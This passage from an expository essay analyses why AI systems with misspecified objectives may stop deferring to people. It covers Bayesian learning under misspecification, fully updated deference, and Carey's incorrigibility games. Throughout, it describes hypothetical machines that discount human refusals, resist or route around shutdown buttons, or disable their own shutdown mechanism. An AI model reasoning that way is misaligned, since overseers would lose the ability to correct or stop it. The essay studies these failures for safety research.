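Rare events can affect which hypothesis is closest. Suppose the taste hypothesis gives a one-in-a-billion chance that Maria buys bruised tomatoes, and the thrift hypothesis gives a one-in-ten chance. If she buys some once, to help a neighbour with a market stall, the odds shift towards thrift by a factor of 100 million. That undoes what the machine learned from about 28 ordinary trips.

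Bayes's rule also doesn't measure whether the winning hypothesis fits the data well. Over 100 trips, the taste hypothesis predicts about 80 expensive purchases, with a standard deviation of 4. Maria makes 60, which is five standard deviations too few. A statistician would reject the hypothesis on this evidence, but the machine only compares it with the thrift hypothesis, which fits even worse.

Finally, the divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts behaviour, not how well the person would fare if the machine acted on it. The simulated robot that concluded the person liked long paths through lava had found the best explanation available to it, even though that explanation was nearly the opposite of the truth.

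### Learning more slowly

One remedy is to make the machine learn more slowly, but this only delays its certainty. Jewson reviews methods that raise the probability of each observation to a power $w$ below 1 before applying Bayes's rule, which leaves the posterior more spread out. With $w = 0.5$, Maria's assistant would need twenty trips to become as confident as it was after ten. The order of the hypotheses stays the same, and for a fixed $w$ the machine still ends up certain of the closest one.

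A different kind of caution does change the outcome. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, studied a learner who moves only part of the way from the old belief to the Bayesian one:

$$\text{new belief} = (1-\gamma_n) \times \text{old belief} + \gamma_n \times \text{Bayesian update}$$

The weight $\gamma_n$ shrinks as observations accumulate, for example as $1/n$. Bervoets and colleagues proved that this learner ends up with the best-predicting *mixture* of the hypotheses, whereas a Bayesian ends up with the best single one. In one of their examples, three outcomes are equally likely, but each of three hypotheses gives a different outcome a probability of 20% and the other two 40% each. An equal mixture gives the correct probabilities, and the cautious learner converges to it.

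A mixture can also predict Maria's purchases. If the machine gives taste a probability of 5/7 and thrift 2/7, it expects her to buy the more expensive tomatoes 60% of the time, which is exactly right. A cautious learner would settle at about 71% sure of taste and never become certain. It would still know nothing about local farms, but its uncertainty would continue to give it a reason to ask, though only when its two hypotheses implied different choices of tomatoes.

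### When the machine's own actions produce the data

Maria buys the same tomatoes whatever the machine infers about her, but an assistant that acts in the world changes the data it learns from. This complicates Berk's result, because the closest hypothesis then depends on what the assistant does.

Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. On average, she sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. She believes sales follow a straight line, $a - bx$, where $x$ is the price. The correct line has $a = 42$ and $b = 4$, but she only considers values of $a$ from 33 to 40 and of $b$ from 3 to 3.5.

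Suppose she charges 2. The line with $a = 40$ and $b = 3$ predicts 34 sales, which is what she sells. It also predicts 10 sales at the high price, for a revenue of 100, so she raises the price. Now she sells only 2 units. One line that matches this has $a = 37$ and $b = 3.5$, and it predicts that the low price would bring in 60, so she lowers the price again. At either price, the beliefs she forms from her sales lead her to switch to the other.

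The only stable outcome is for her to charge the low price 35 times out of 36. Her best-fitting line then has $a = 40$ and $b = 10/3$, which gives an expected revenue of about 66.7 at either price. She thinks the two prices are equally good, although one earns more than three times as much as the other.

This is an example of what Esponda and Pouzo call a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*. It has two conditions. The agent's strategy must be optimal given her beliefs, and her beliefs must give all their weight to the hypotheses that minimise

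$$K(\sigma, \theta) = \sum_x \sigma(x)\; D_{KL}\big(Q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(x)$ is how often she takes action $x$, $Q$ is the true distribution of consequences and $Q_\theta$ is the distribution that hypothesis $\theta$ predicts. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if behaviour settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) point out in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* that it doesn't always settle down.

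If a deferential machine never takes some action, the weights $\sigma(x)$ are zero for errors about that action's consequences, and no amount of experience will correct those errors. For example, a machine that has stopped asking for permission no longer learns whether permission would have been given.

A false model can still lead to the right behaviour. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who faces progressive taxes but believes the tax is a fixed sum plus a constant share of income. Under their assumptions, she learns the correct expected marginal tax rate (the tax on an extra unit of income) at her income level, and works the optimal amount. If she instead believes the tax is only a constant share of income, she learns her average tax rate, which is lower than the marginal rate, and works too much. So the harm depends on whether the error distorts the estimate used to make the decision.

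Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, found a class of cases where learning makes outcomes steadily worse. They study a person who overrates his ability and never revises that opinion. When his team does worse than he expected, he blames his teammates and takes more control. Because he is less able than he thinks, this lowers the team's performance, which he takes as further evidence against his teammates.

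In their simplest version, the average result is

$$a + \phi - L(e - \phi)$$

where $a$ is the person's ability, $\phi$ is the quality of the conditions he works in, and $e$ is his action, which should match $\phi$. The function $L$ is the loss from a mismatch. Suppose $a$ and $\phi$ are really zero, he believes $a$ is 1, and each unit of mismatch costs roughly 0.8.

If he has to keep his action at the correct value of zero, the average result is zero. He explains the shortfall by lowering his estimate of $\phi$ to −0.56, which is wrong but harmless because his action is fixed. He believes that his ability adds 1, the conditions subtract 0.56, and his fixed action subtracts another 0.44.

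If he can adjust his action, he moves it to −0.56. This creates a real mismatch, which lowers the result to −0.44 when he expected 0.44. He lowers his estimate again, to about −1.05, and changes his action to match. The process ends when the estimate reaches −5. He then expects a result of 1 − 5 = −4, and gets −4.

| The person | Loss per unit of mismatch | Final estimate of $\phi$ (truth: 0) | Result lost |
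|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates himself by 1, action fixed | 0.8 | −0.56 | 0 |
| Overrates himself by 1, action free | 0.8 | −5 | 4 |
| Overrates himself by 1, action free | 0.9 | −10 | 9 |
| Underrates himself by 1, action free | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

As the third row illustrates, he ends up further from the truth when mistakes do more harm. The last row illustrates their result that an underconfident person never loses more than the amount by which he underrates himself. When he changes his action, the outcome gets worse, which pulls his estimate back towards the truth.

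An assistant could fall into the same trap if it overrated its own plans while learning how reliable its user's guidance was. It would blame poor results on her guidance, consult her less, and get worse results. The model's main condition would hold, because the assistant should consult its user less if it is more able and more if she is more reliable. If designers can't get an assistant's estimate of its own ability exactly right, they would do better to set it too low.

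*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports a laboratory test in which overconfident people did behave this way. They repeatedly chose poor actions, misread the results and moved further from the truth. The experiment supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often it would arise in machines, because the subjects were people with a self-image to protect.

Heidhues and colleagues also proved that the final belief passes a natural check on the model, because the random variation the person thinks he has seen matches the variation he should see. He predicts his average results correctly, so he has no reason to suspect that he is causing them.

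### How refusals get explained away

The same thing can happen to a human's objections. Suppose a machine proposes an action that all its candidate objectives favour, and it gives odds of 99 to 1 that the human's error rate is 1% rather than 50%.

If she refuses, the machine can only interpret the refusal as a mistake, because every candidate objective favours the action. A mistake is 50 times more likely if her error rate is 50% than if it is 1%, so the odds that she is unreliable rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about 34%. A second refusal multiplies the odds by 50 again.

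| Refusals in a row | Probability that she is unreliable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 96% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

The machine's confidence that the action is good never falls, because the action is good under every hypothesis. Her objections only raise the probability it assigns to her being unreliable, and that probability falls slowly when she approves. Each approval multiplies the odds that she is unreliable by 0.50/0.99, or about a half, so it takes six approvals to offset one refusal.

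Suppose the action really is bad for her and she refuses it 99% of the time. The hypothesis that she errs half the time has a divergence of 0.64 from her behaviour, and the hypothesis that she errs 1% of the time has a divergence of 4.5. By Berk's result, the machine settles on the hypothesis with the lower divergence, so it concludes that her decisions are no better than a coin toss, even though she is right 99 times in 100.

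Improving the model of human error can make the machine's conclusion worse. Coin tosses poorly describe the choices of someone who nearly always refuses, so the designers might allow error rates of up to 100%. The machine would then find that an error rate of 99% fits her behaviour perfectly, and conclude that she is almost always wrong.

Adding the right objective to the machine's candidates helps a great deal. Suppose the machine gives a probability of one in a million to an objective under which the action is bad. Each refusal is almost twice as likely if the action is bad and she is careful as it is if the action is good and she decides at random. After 14 refusals in a row, the correct explanation becomes the most probable. Until then, the machine mostly attributes her refusals to random decisions, and it will only see 14 refusals if it keeps asking.

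### The problem of fully updated deference

Learning also weakens a machine's incentive to defer, just as confidence left Rob with little to gain by asking about the hotel. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to the whole approach starts from this point. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains the objection with a worked example.

The machine considers three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, equally likely at first. No single outcome is good under all three. The machine believes the humans know which one is right and would achieve fairly good results under it if left to themselves. It begins to pursue $U_1$, and its programmers reach for the off switch. It concludes that $U_1$ is wrong and gives $U_2$ and $U_3$ a probability of one half each.

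Suppose the best the machine could achieve under the correct function is worth 100, and pursuing the wrong function is worth nothing.

| Option | Expected value to the machine |
|---|---|
| Keep pursuing $U_1$ | 0 |
| Pursue $U_2$ alone, or $U_3$ alone | 50 |
| Pursue the best compromise between them | 55 |
| Shut down and leave it to the humans | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which is right, then pursue it | 95 |

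With only the first four options, the machine accepts shutdown. In general, it does so whenever

$$0.5\,U_2(c) + 0.5\,U_3(c) \;<\; 0.5\,U_2(v_2) + 0.5\,U_3(v_3)$$

where $c$ is the outcome of the best compromise, and $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the outcomes the humans would bring about if $U_2$ or $U_3$ were correct. The machine can think itself far more capable than the humans and still accept, because they would aim at the right target and it would have to hedge. This works best with many dissimilar candidates. If the only possibilities are paperclips and staples, a universe with half of each will probably beat anything humans would do.

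The fifth option defeats the argument, because a machine that can find out what the humans want by studying them no longer has to hedge, and the humans lose their advantage. The machine can protect itself even before it has learned anything, because it can foresee that it will learn. Once it has learned all it can, it maximises the probability-weighted average of the remaining utility functions as if that average were a fixed goal, and any doubt it cannot resolve has no further effect.

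Yudkowsky considers two ways to stop the machine from expecting to learn. One is to make it believe that human behaviour reveals little about which function is right. But if the humans can do something fairly good under every remaining function, the machine can probably do something better under every one, so it has no reason to defer to them. The other is to give it uncertainty that no observation could resolve, but then the humans don't know the answer either, and deferring to them is pointless. Deference is worthwhile only if the humans' behaviour is informative, and in that case the machine can learn from it.

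Defenders of assistance games have a good reply, which is that if the correct utility function is among the machine's candidates, the 95 in the last row is accurate. The humans would get 60 by switching the machine off and 95 by leaving it on, so a machine that resists serves them better than one that gives in. A machine that wrongly expected 95 would be making an ordinary error, and more capable machines should make fewer such errors. On this view, the example is alarming only because the humans' true preferences are not among $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, so the fault lies in the prior. In principle, a machine could give some probability to every utility function that a computer program can express, although no real machine could carry out the calculation.

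This reply is right about the source of the trouble, but it concedes the main point. Many critics already expect the prior to be wrong, or expect human behaviour to fit several sets of values equally well. They wanted deference so that people could still correct a machine whose learning had gone wrong. The argument shows that uncertainty about preferences does not provide this in the long run. It protects people while the machine has more to learn from them, but after that their protection depends on whether the machine has learned their preferences correctly.

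Giving every computable utility function some probability wouldn't be enough either. Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations predict a person's behaviour exactly as well as the sensible one does, so the odds between them stay at their prior values.

Some researchers worry less because they think the long run is far off, or that the study of human psychology will keep improving the prior as machines become more capable. Shutdown may also be worth more than 60, since people would probably then build and use a better version of the machine. These points have some merit. But Maria's assistant was 99.8% sure of a false hypothesis after ten trips, so a machine with a small hypothesis space can reach the long run quickly.

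### Russell and Yudkowsky

In 2022, Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky discussed the argument in an exchange that the blogger Scott Alexander published that year in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. (CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley.) In Alexander's version, a machine is sure that people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. If people try to switch it off, it has a reason to resist, ask for their favourite colour, and carry on.

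Russell objected that a machine could only reach such a belief if its designers had given every other objective a probability of zero. In his view, the example just restates the familiar point that a machine with a fixed goal has an incentive to avoid being switched off. Yudkowsky replied that the machine doesn't have to be certain, because it stops learning once further evidence is no longer worth collecting. He expects that, under any learning rule we can currently write down, its average utility function at that point will be disastrously far from human values.

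Russell also pointed out that staying on to observe is an action. By the logic of the off-switch game, the machine should propose it and let the humans decide, unless it is already certain of their answer. He saw no problem if staying on is guaranteed to be harmless. Otherwise, the machine has a reason to ask. But in Yudkowsky's example, staying on to learn beats shutdown under both $U_2$ and $U_3$, so even a slight disadvantage to asking, or slight doubt about the humans' judgment, is enough to make the machine stay on without asking. If the humans refused, the machine would trust their judgment less.

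Russell's other arguments are about how much harm a wrong objective would do. He compared learning preferences to writing a program for square roots, which is progress even though it is not yet the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is probably far simpler than the values themselves, but said that this does not make the machine accept shutdown. Russell added that if maximising the wrong objective still gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would be much better off than without the machine. That is true, but it assumes that a small error in the objective causes a small loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss can be unlimited when an objective omits something people care about.

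Alexander declined to pick a winner between Russell and Yudkowsky, but thought their real disagreement was over whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. Berk's theorem largely settles that this can happen if the machine updates by Bayes's rule within a fixed hypothesis space that excludes the truth. Russell is right that the fault lies in the prior, but uncertainty within that prior doesn't repair it, as Yudkowsky argues.

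### Would a good reasoner notice?

Some people find this too pessimistic about the machine, because a competent scientist whose theories kept failing would look for a new one. Suppose people keep trying to switch a machine off, and all its hypotheses give 30 such refusals in a row a probability of one in a billion. The machine, they would argue, should conclude that its hypotheses leave something out.

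A sensible person would suspect that every hypothesis was wrong, but Bayes's rule doesn't include that step. It divides by the total probability of the evidence so that the posterior adds up to one, and as a result the posterior doesn't show how improbable the evidence was overall. If the refusals were a million times less likely under every hypothesis, the posterior would be the same.

The machine would therefore need a separate test of whether its best hypothesis is good enough, and a low probability is not such a test by itself. If the human decides at random, every sequence of 30 approvals and refusals has a probability of about one in a billion, including ordinary mixtures of the two. Thirty refusals in a row are suspicious because they form a pattern that random decisions would rarely produce. The machine has to look for such patterns, and statisticians have developed methods for this.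 Even then, the test detects a problem only if the hypotheses fit the data badly. A machine that allows for an error rate of 99% would give 30 refusals in a row a probability of about 74%, so the test would not flag them.

Once the machine detects that its hypotheses may all be wrong, it needs a source of new ones and a rule for assigning them probabilities. Bayes's rule supplies neither. The new hypotheses also have to address the part of the model that is wrong. After a long run of refusals, the machine could generate new hypotheses about what the person wants or about why people make mistakes. And if its description of the world leaves out what the person is objecting to, it can't express the correct hypothesis at all.

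Yudkowsky wants something more demanding, a machine that expects its reasoning about human preferences to go wrong even after accounting for that expectation. He compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever city he chooses. Decision theorists can describe the man's situation, but nobody has turned it into a design for a machine. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that uses sets of probability distributions, changes the updating rule itself.

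A simpler idea is to reserve some probability for a hypothesis called "something else". Suppose that in the refusal example this starts at 1%, "the human is unreliable" at 1%, and "the human is careful" at 98%. For the machine to update on a refusal, its designers must choose how likely a refusal is under "something else". If they choose 90%, two refusals raise the probability of "something else" to about 76%. If they choose 50%, "something else" stays tied with "the human is unreliable" however often she refuses.

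The designers also have to decide what the action is worth if "something else" is true. The machine can't learn this value, because that hypothesis doesn't describe what she wants. If they choose a large negative number, the machine will stop when she keeps objecting. But it will stop because of a number they picked, and they made the machine uncertain so that they wouldn't have to get such numbers right.

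## How deference fails when the candidate objectives are wrong

A machine can still defer when its candidate objectives leave out the true one. Suppose the expensive hotel that Rob, the assistant, can book for Alice is really worth −30 to her because it is an hour from her meeting. Rob believes the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90, with all values in between equally likely, so all his candidates are wrong. But he gives a 10% probability to values below zero. If he thinks Alice is rational, he expects 40.5 from asking and 40 from booking outright, so he asks. Alice refuses and ends up with 0 instead of −30. Rob still doesn't know how bad the booking would have been, but he only needed to learn whether its value was negative.

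Now suppose Rob believes the booking is worth between 10 and 90. He expects 50 from booking outright. If he thinks Alice's error rate is $\varepsilon$, he expects $50(1-\varepsilon)$ from asking, because he would take any refusal to be a mistake. He is indifferent if the error rate is zero, but at one in a thousand he expects 0.05 more from booking, so he books and Alice loses 30.

### The sign condition

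The two cases differ in whether Rob's candidates disagree about the sign of $U$, the value of the action compared with shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a machine that believes the human is rational has a strictly positive incentive to defer only if it gives some probability to each sign. This condition depends on the machine's belief, not on the true value of $U$, so a machine can be wrong about every number and still defer, as long as it thinks the action might be worse than switching off.

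Deference therefore protects the user only in some cases. Maria's shopping assistant, which considers only taste and thrift, has a reason to ask about tomatoes that are tasty but expensive, because they are good under one candidate objective and bad under the other. It has no reason to ask about tasty, cheap tomatoes flown in from abroad, because they are good under both, but Maria wants local produce and would refuse them.

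An action can also be bad under every candidate objective. The machine then switches itself off, which may prevent a good action but does no other harm if switching off is safe.

### How thin the margin can be

Even when the candidates disagree, the machine defers only if it trusts the human's answer enough. If Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90, booking outright is worth 40 to him and asking is worth $40.5 - 41\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance of a wrong answer. Asking is therefore better only if that chance is below about 1.2%, the threshold Neth calculated.

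If the booking is really worth −30, Alice's loss depends heavily on which side of this threshold Rob's estimate of her error rate falls. Suppose Alice gives the right answer 99 times in 100. If Rob correctly puts her error rate at 1%, he asks, and she loses 0.3 on average. If he puts it at 2%, he books without asking, and she loses 30.

For a belief spread evenly from $-a$ to $b$, with $b \geq a$, the threshold is $a^2/(a^2+b^2)$. Because $a$ is squared, the threshold is very sensitive to the worst outcome Rob considers possible.

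| Lowest value Rob considers (highest: 90) | Error rate above which he stops asking |
|---|---|
| −1 | about 0.01% |
| −10 | about 1.2% |
| −30 | 10% |
| −60 | about 31% |
| −90 | 50% |

Alice can make two kinds of mistake, and they affect Rob very differently. Wängberg and colleagues allow a separate error rate for each. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{good}}$ be how often she refuses a good booking and $\varepsilon_{\text{bad}}$ how often she approves a bad one. With $G$ and $L$ again standing for the expected gain from good outcomes and the expected loss from bad ones, asking is better than booking outright when

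$$(1-\varepsilon_{\text{bad}})\,L \;>\; \varepsilon_{\text{good}}\,G$$

For a belief between −10 and 90, $G$ is 40.5 and $L$ is 0.5. Rob will keep asking Alice even if she approves half of the bad bookings, provided she never refuses a good one. But if she never approves a bad one, he stops asking once she refuses more than about one good booking in 81. Rob therefore stops deferring to an overcautious supervisor much sooner than to a careless one, which is the opposite of what safety requires.

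Neth also points out that deferring is different from learning. When Rob defers, he commits to Alice's answer. Suppose he could instead hear her answer and then decide for himself, and he thinks her error rate is 2%. If she says no, he becomes about 84% sure that she doesn't want the hotel. But he still expects to gain 45 if she does want it and lose only 5 if she doesn't, so booking is worth about 2.8 on average, and he books whether she says yes or no.

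In this example, Rob interprets the refusal sensibly, but he wrongly believes that an unwanted booking leaves Alice only 5 worse off on average. If he thought it left her 30 worse off, the same refusal would stop him.

### A sign error in the machine's objective

In the cases above, Rob's range of values stopped too soon. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built a series of games around a cruder mistake, a plus sign where there should be a minus. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for assistance games.)

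The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error has given the machine the formula $2 + 52\theta$ instead, and the machine does not account for the possibility of such an error. The human orders it to take one of these actions, and it treats her order as evidence about $\theta$. It assumes that she chooses at random less than 1% of the time and otherwise orders the better action.

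| Machine's formula | $\theta$ | True value of the risky action | Value the machine calculates | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 2 | 2 | 45% |
| Correct | 1 | −50 | −50 | 45% |
| Faulty | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5% |
| Faulty | 1 | −50 | 54 | 5% |

The faulty machine estimates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders. In the 5% of cases where $\theta$ is also 1, the result is −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No other case can yield more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever orders she gives.

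Carey then adds a shutdown button, which the human can use after the machine has started the risky action but before it does any damage. The button doesn't help, because the faulty machine compares shutdown, worth 0, with its own figures of 2 and 54, and continues. It also learns nothing from the shutdown order, because shutdown is not the best choice under either value of $\theta$, and the machine treats the order as a mistake that is equally unlikely under both values.

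The button works if the designers hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown order regardless of what it calculates. The human can then order the safe action, and order shutdown if the machine starts on the risky one. A correct machine takes the safe action, for a value of 1. A faulty one disobeys, reaches the point where the button works, and stops, for a value of 0. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The human doesn't have to know in advance which machine she has, because she can identify a faulty one when it disobeys.

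But this protection fails if the machine can reach the risky outcome by a route that avoids the button. The faulty machine knows that it will have to obey a shutdown order and that the human occasionally gives a wrong one. Since it is sure that shutdown would be a mistake, even a small chance of being shut down gives it a reason to take the other route. Rob reasoned the same way when he believed the booking was worth at least 10. The −50 outcome occurs again in 5% of cases, and the human again loses on average.

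One of the two patches Carey considers is to give the machine a large reward for shutting down. The faulty machine then stops when told to, but the correct machine also prefers shutting down to doing anything useful, so the game is worth exactly zero to the human.

The other patch is *utility indifference*, an idea from the researcher Stuart Armstrong. A machine that shuts down receives the reward it would have expected from carrying on, so it has no reason to seek or avoid shutdown. In the simplest version, the designers base this compensation on what the machine expects once it has reached the button. Passing the button and going around it are then worth the same to the machine, so any small difference can decide which it does. If the detour is slightly worse for the machine, it passes the button and the human can again secure 0.9. If the machine can gain slightly from the detour, perhaps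 by putting the button's parts or computing resources to another use, it goes around and the human loses on average. The detour can also represent the machine removing its own shutdown mechanism, so this version gives it no dependable reason to keep that mechanism.

The designers could instead set the compensation at what the machine would expect if it avoided shutdown. The machine would then be indifferent, and its choice would often be undefined. The designers could program it to follow the human whenever it is indifferent, but it would be indifferent at every point where shutdown was possible, so it would never act on its own judgment there. Carey does not solve this problem.

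One could object that any method fails if someone programs it wrongly, and that the machine should have allowed for a sign error. Allowing for one would work very well in this game. Suppose the faulty machine gives the correct formula a 1% probability and puts the chance that the human wrongly orders the safe action at 1 in 200. Before she speaks, it puts the probability that the risky action is worth −50 at 0.5%. When she orders the safe action, that probability rises to 50%, and the machine obeys.

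However, designers can only allow for errors they have thought of. Carey argues that a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that no real machine could do the calculations. Its designers would have to use approximations, which can contain errors of their own. He adds that a shutdown button is meant for when every other safeguard has failed, so it should not depend on the reward function being right.

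### Orders that no candidate can justify

Carey's machine had a simple bug. A more common mistake is to leave out something the person cares about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulated how this mistake affects obedience.

In each round, a human orders a robot to take one of 10 actions, and the robot decides whether to comply. Each action has 10 features with randomly drawn values, and its worth is a weighted sum of them. Only the human knows the weights. She is noisily rational, so she usually orders a good action but not always the best one. The robot estimates the weights from all her orders so far and takes the action that looks best under that estimate. Milli and colleagues measured how often the robot followed orders and how much more value it produced than a robot that always obeys.

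With the right features, the robot did better than the obedient one. As it learned, it became less obedient, until it followed only the orders that were actually best. Milli and colleagues then changed the features it could see:

| Features in the robot's model | Obedience, compared with the correct model | Value, compared with always obeying |
|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Lower | Can be worse |
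| Some irrelevant ones added | Higher | Better, and still reaches the maximum |

Irrelevant features do little harm because the robot eventually learns to give them no weight. Missing features are worse because, as Milli and colleagues proved, a robot of this kind never follows an order that no candidate objective could justify. Suppose a delivery robot can travel at three speeds, and each of its candidate objectives gives speed a fixed value per kilometre per hour, either positive or negative. Under each candidate, the best speed is then either the fastest or the slowest. If its owner orders the middle speed, because she is in a hurry but the top speed would wake her neighbours, no candidate can justify the order, so the robot ignores it however often she repeats it.

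A robot whose model is missing features will often get orders that no set of weights can justify. If ten actions differ in only one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values can be best, so the robot would reject orders for the other eight. If they differ at random in nine or more features, each action is best under some set of weights, so the robot could justify any order.

Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features. Hadfield-Menell described a drawback of this in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. A machine that can learn about more features has more possible objectives to choose between, so people have to give it more information before it becomes useful.

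The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, distinguished between calculated deference, where the machine weighs the human's instruction against its own judgment, and uncalculated deference, where it simply does what she says. Hadfield-Menell thought the choice depends on how well the designers think they have identified the relevant features. He thought a self-driving car roughly qualifies for calculated deference, but that where the designers are less sure, the machine should simply defer, at least for a long initial period.

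Filan also asked whether a machine could tell an irrational human from one who cares about something the machine can't see. Hadfield-Menell replied that in at least some cases it can't, because behaviour alone doesn't settle what a person values, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved. This makes the finding about missing features less useful, because a robot that ignores the order for the middle speed can't be sure which mistake it is making.

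### Why some estimates survive a wrong error rate

The robot also has to assume something about how erratic the human is. Milli and colleagues found that a mistake here may have no effect on its actions, depending on how it estimates the weights. With $\phi(a)$ for the features of action $a$, $\theta$ for the human's weights and $\beta$ for how erratic she is, the probability that she orders $a$ is proportional to

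$$e^{\,\theta\cdot\phi(a)/\beta}$$

A *maximum-likelihood* estimate is the set of weights that makes her actual orders most probable, regardless of the prior. Because $\theta$ and $\beta$ appear only as a ratio, the orders can't determine the two separately. If her true $\beta$ is 2 and the robot assumes 4, its estimates of every weight and every action's value double, so it still ranks the same action highest.

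A robot that averages over its posterior lacks this protection. Its prior has a definite scale, so the assumed $\beta$ determines how much weight her orders get relative to the prior. If the robot thinks she is very erratic, it mostly keeps its prior beliefs. If it thinks she is nearly perfect, her orders soon outweigh the prior. Averaging gives the highest expected value when the model is correct, but it is more fragile when the model is wrong.

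Maximum likelihood also makes the robot more obedient at the start. If the designers limit the size of the weights, the robot follows the human's first order whenever some candidate could justify it. It therefore follows any first order that a robot using another estimate would follow. Milli and colleagues use this property to detect missing features.

These results apply only to people who follow the noisily rational formula with some value of $\beta$, and the Minecraft players that Laidlaw and colleagues recorded did not behave as the formula predicts. The results also cover only obedience to an order that the robot has already received without giving anything up to get it. A maximum-likelihood estimate is a single set of weights, so a robot that relies on it has no uncertainty about what an action is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a machine that is certain of $U$ has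 no reason to defer unless the human is perfectly rational. A robot could therefore be very good at following orders and still prefer to act before anyone gives one.

### Should a machine sometimes disobey?

Some disobedience is desirable, as with the toddler in the self-driving car. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that has a correct model and acts on its posterior mean never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if the human is perfectly rational, and the obedient robot falls further behind when the human makes more mistakes.

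When the machine's model is correct, its failures to defer tend to be mild. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes an off-switch game with 100 rounds and two possible actions. The machine proposes the first action and the human tells it to switch off. It correctly concludes that the action is worse than doing nothing, but the second action might be valuable and 99 rounds remain. So it stays on, does nothing that round, and proposes the second action in the next. If the human can also answer "wait", she can reject an action without ordering a shutdown, and the machine no longer has a reason to ignore a shutdown order.

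Freedman and Gleave also consider a machine for which asking takes time and effort. It sometimes acts without asking, but still switches off when told to. In most of their cases, a machine that fails to defer pauses or looks for more information, and is unlikely to take the action the human rejected. One commenter on the post argued that the crucial assumption is instead that the machine's model is correct. If the machine knows what kinds of mistakes people make, those mistakes do little damage. Carey's games support the commenter, because the faulty machine takes the action the human tried to stop.

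Neth replies that the case for disobedience still depends on having a good prior. Suppose two versions of Rob both think Alice's error rate is 5%, but one believes the booking is worth between −30 and 90 and the other believes it is worth between −10 and 90. The first asks and the second books, and each correctly maximises expected value given his beliefs. If the booking is really worth −30, the second has made a serious mistake because his designers set the lower limit too high.

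Neth borrows an example from Russell with much higher stakes than a hotel bill, in which the machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough in the plan and has a little doubt about whether it would understand people's answer correctly, it goes ahead without asking. Neth accepts that a machine might defer in most cases, but a single failure could be irreversible. He also sees no good reason to expect failures to be rare, because people often give misleading signals about what they want, even to themselves.

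Designers could try to make the machine believe that people never err, since deferring to a rational human is never worse than acting. But this false belief would make the machine bad at many tasks that involve people. Neth gives the example of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Freedman and Gleave add that if a person approved a subtly harmful plan by mistake, the machine would take the approval as proof that the plan was good and draw further wrong conclusions from it.

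Neth sees a general dilemma in trying to prove that a machine will defer. Strong assumptions about the machine and the human allow a proof, but real machines and people may not satisfy them. Weaker assumptions are more likely to hold, but little follows from them.

One response is to stop relying on uncertainty about preferences to produce deference. Carey proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that watches for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the machine. The machine should have no incentive to damage or avoid the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the machine's prior and reward function are wrong. Carey thought this was feasible within an assistance game but did not construct an example.

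*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) pursues a similar idea by giving the machine several separate objectives. One concerns whether the off switch works, meaning that the machine would end up off if it waited and the human told it to switch off. The paper proves that a small set of such objectives guarantees that the machine is *corrigible*, or accepts correction, including shutdown, in an adapted, one-round version of the partially observable game that Garber and colleagues introduced. The machine still relies on its own beliefs about whether the switch works, and those could be wrong too, but an off switch is much easier to describe completely than a person's preferences.

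## Decision rules for someone who believes all their models are wrong

When Rob booked the hotel without asking, he treated his beliefs about Alice as correct and chose the action with the highest expected value. Economists, statisticians and control engineers have devised other rules for people who have a model but don't fully trust it. A designer could give Rob one of these rules without changing his list of candidate objectives.

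The rules are easy to compare in a simplified version of the booking, where Alice has one of two objectives. The booking is worth 45 to her if she cares about comfort and −5 if she cares about thrift, and Rob gives these objectives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. These are the average values and probabilities of the good and bad cases when Rob believed the booking was worth between −10 and 90. The expected value of booking is 0.9 × 45 − 0.1 × 5 = 40, and doing nothing is worth 0.

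Decision theorists use the word *state* for the unknown facts that determine how an action turns out. In economics, the state might be next year's growth rate, and people already know how much they would like each result. Here the state is Alice's objective $\theta$, and $u(a,\theta)$ is the value of action $a$ to her if $\theta$ is her objective. A *model* is a probability distribution over objectives, such as Rob's 0.9 and 0.1. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) remark in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* that their theory would need only modest changes to allow unknown parameters in the utility function, as here. Economists usually suppose that some true probability distribution generates the growth rate, but Alice has one objective, so a "correct" model of her has to mean something like the probabilities that the evidence supports.

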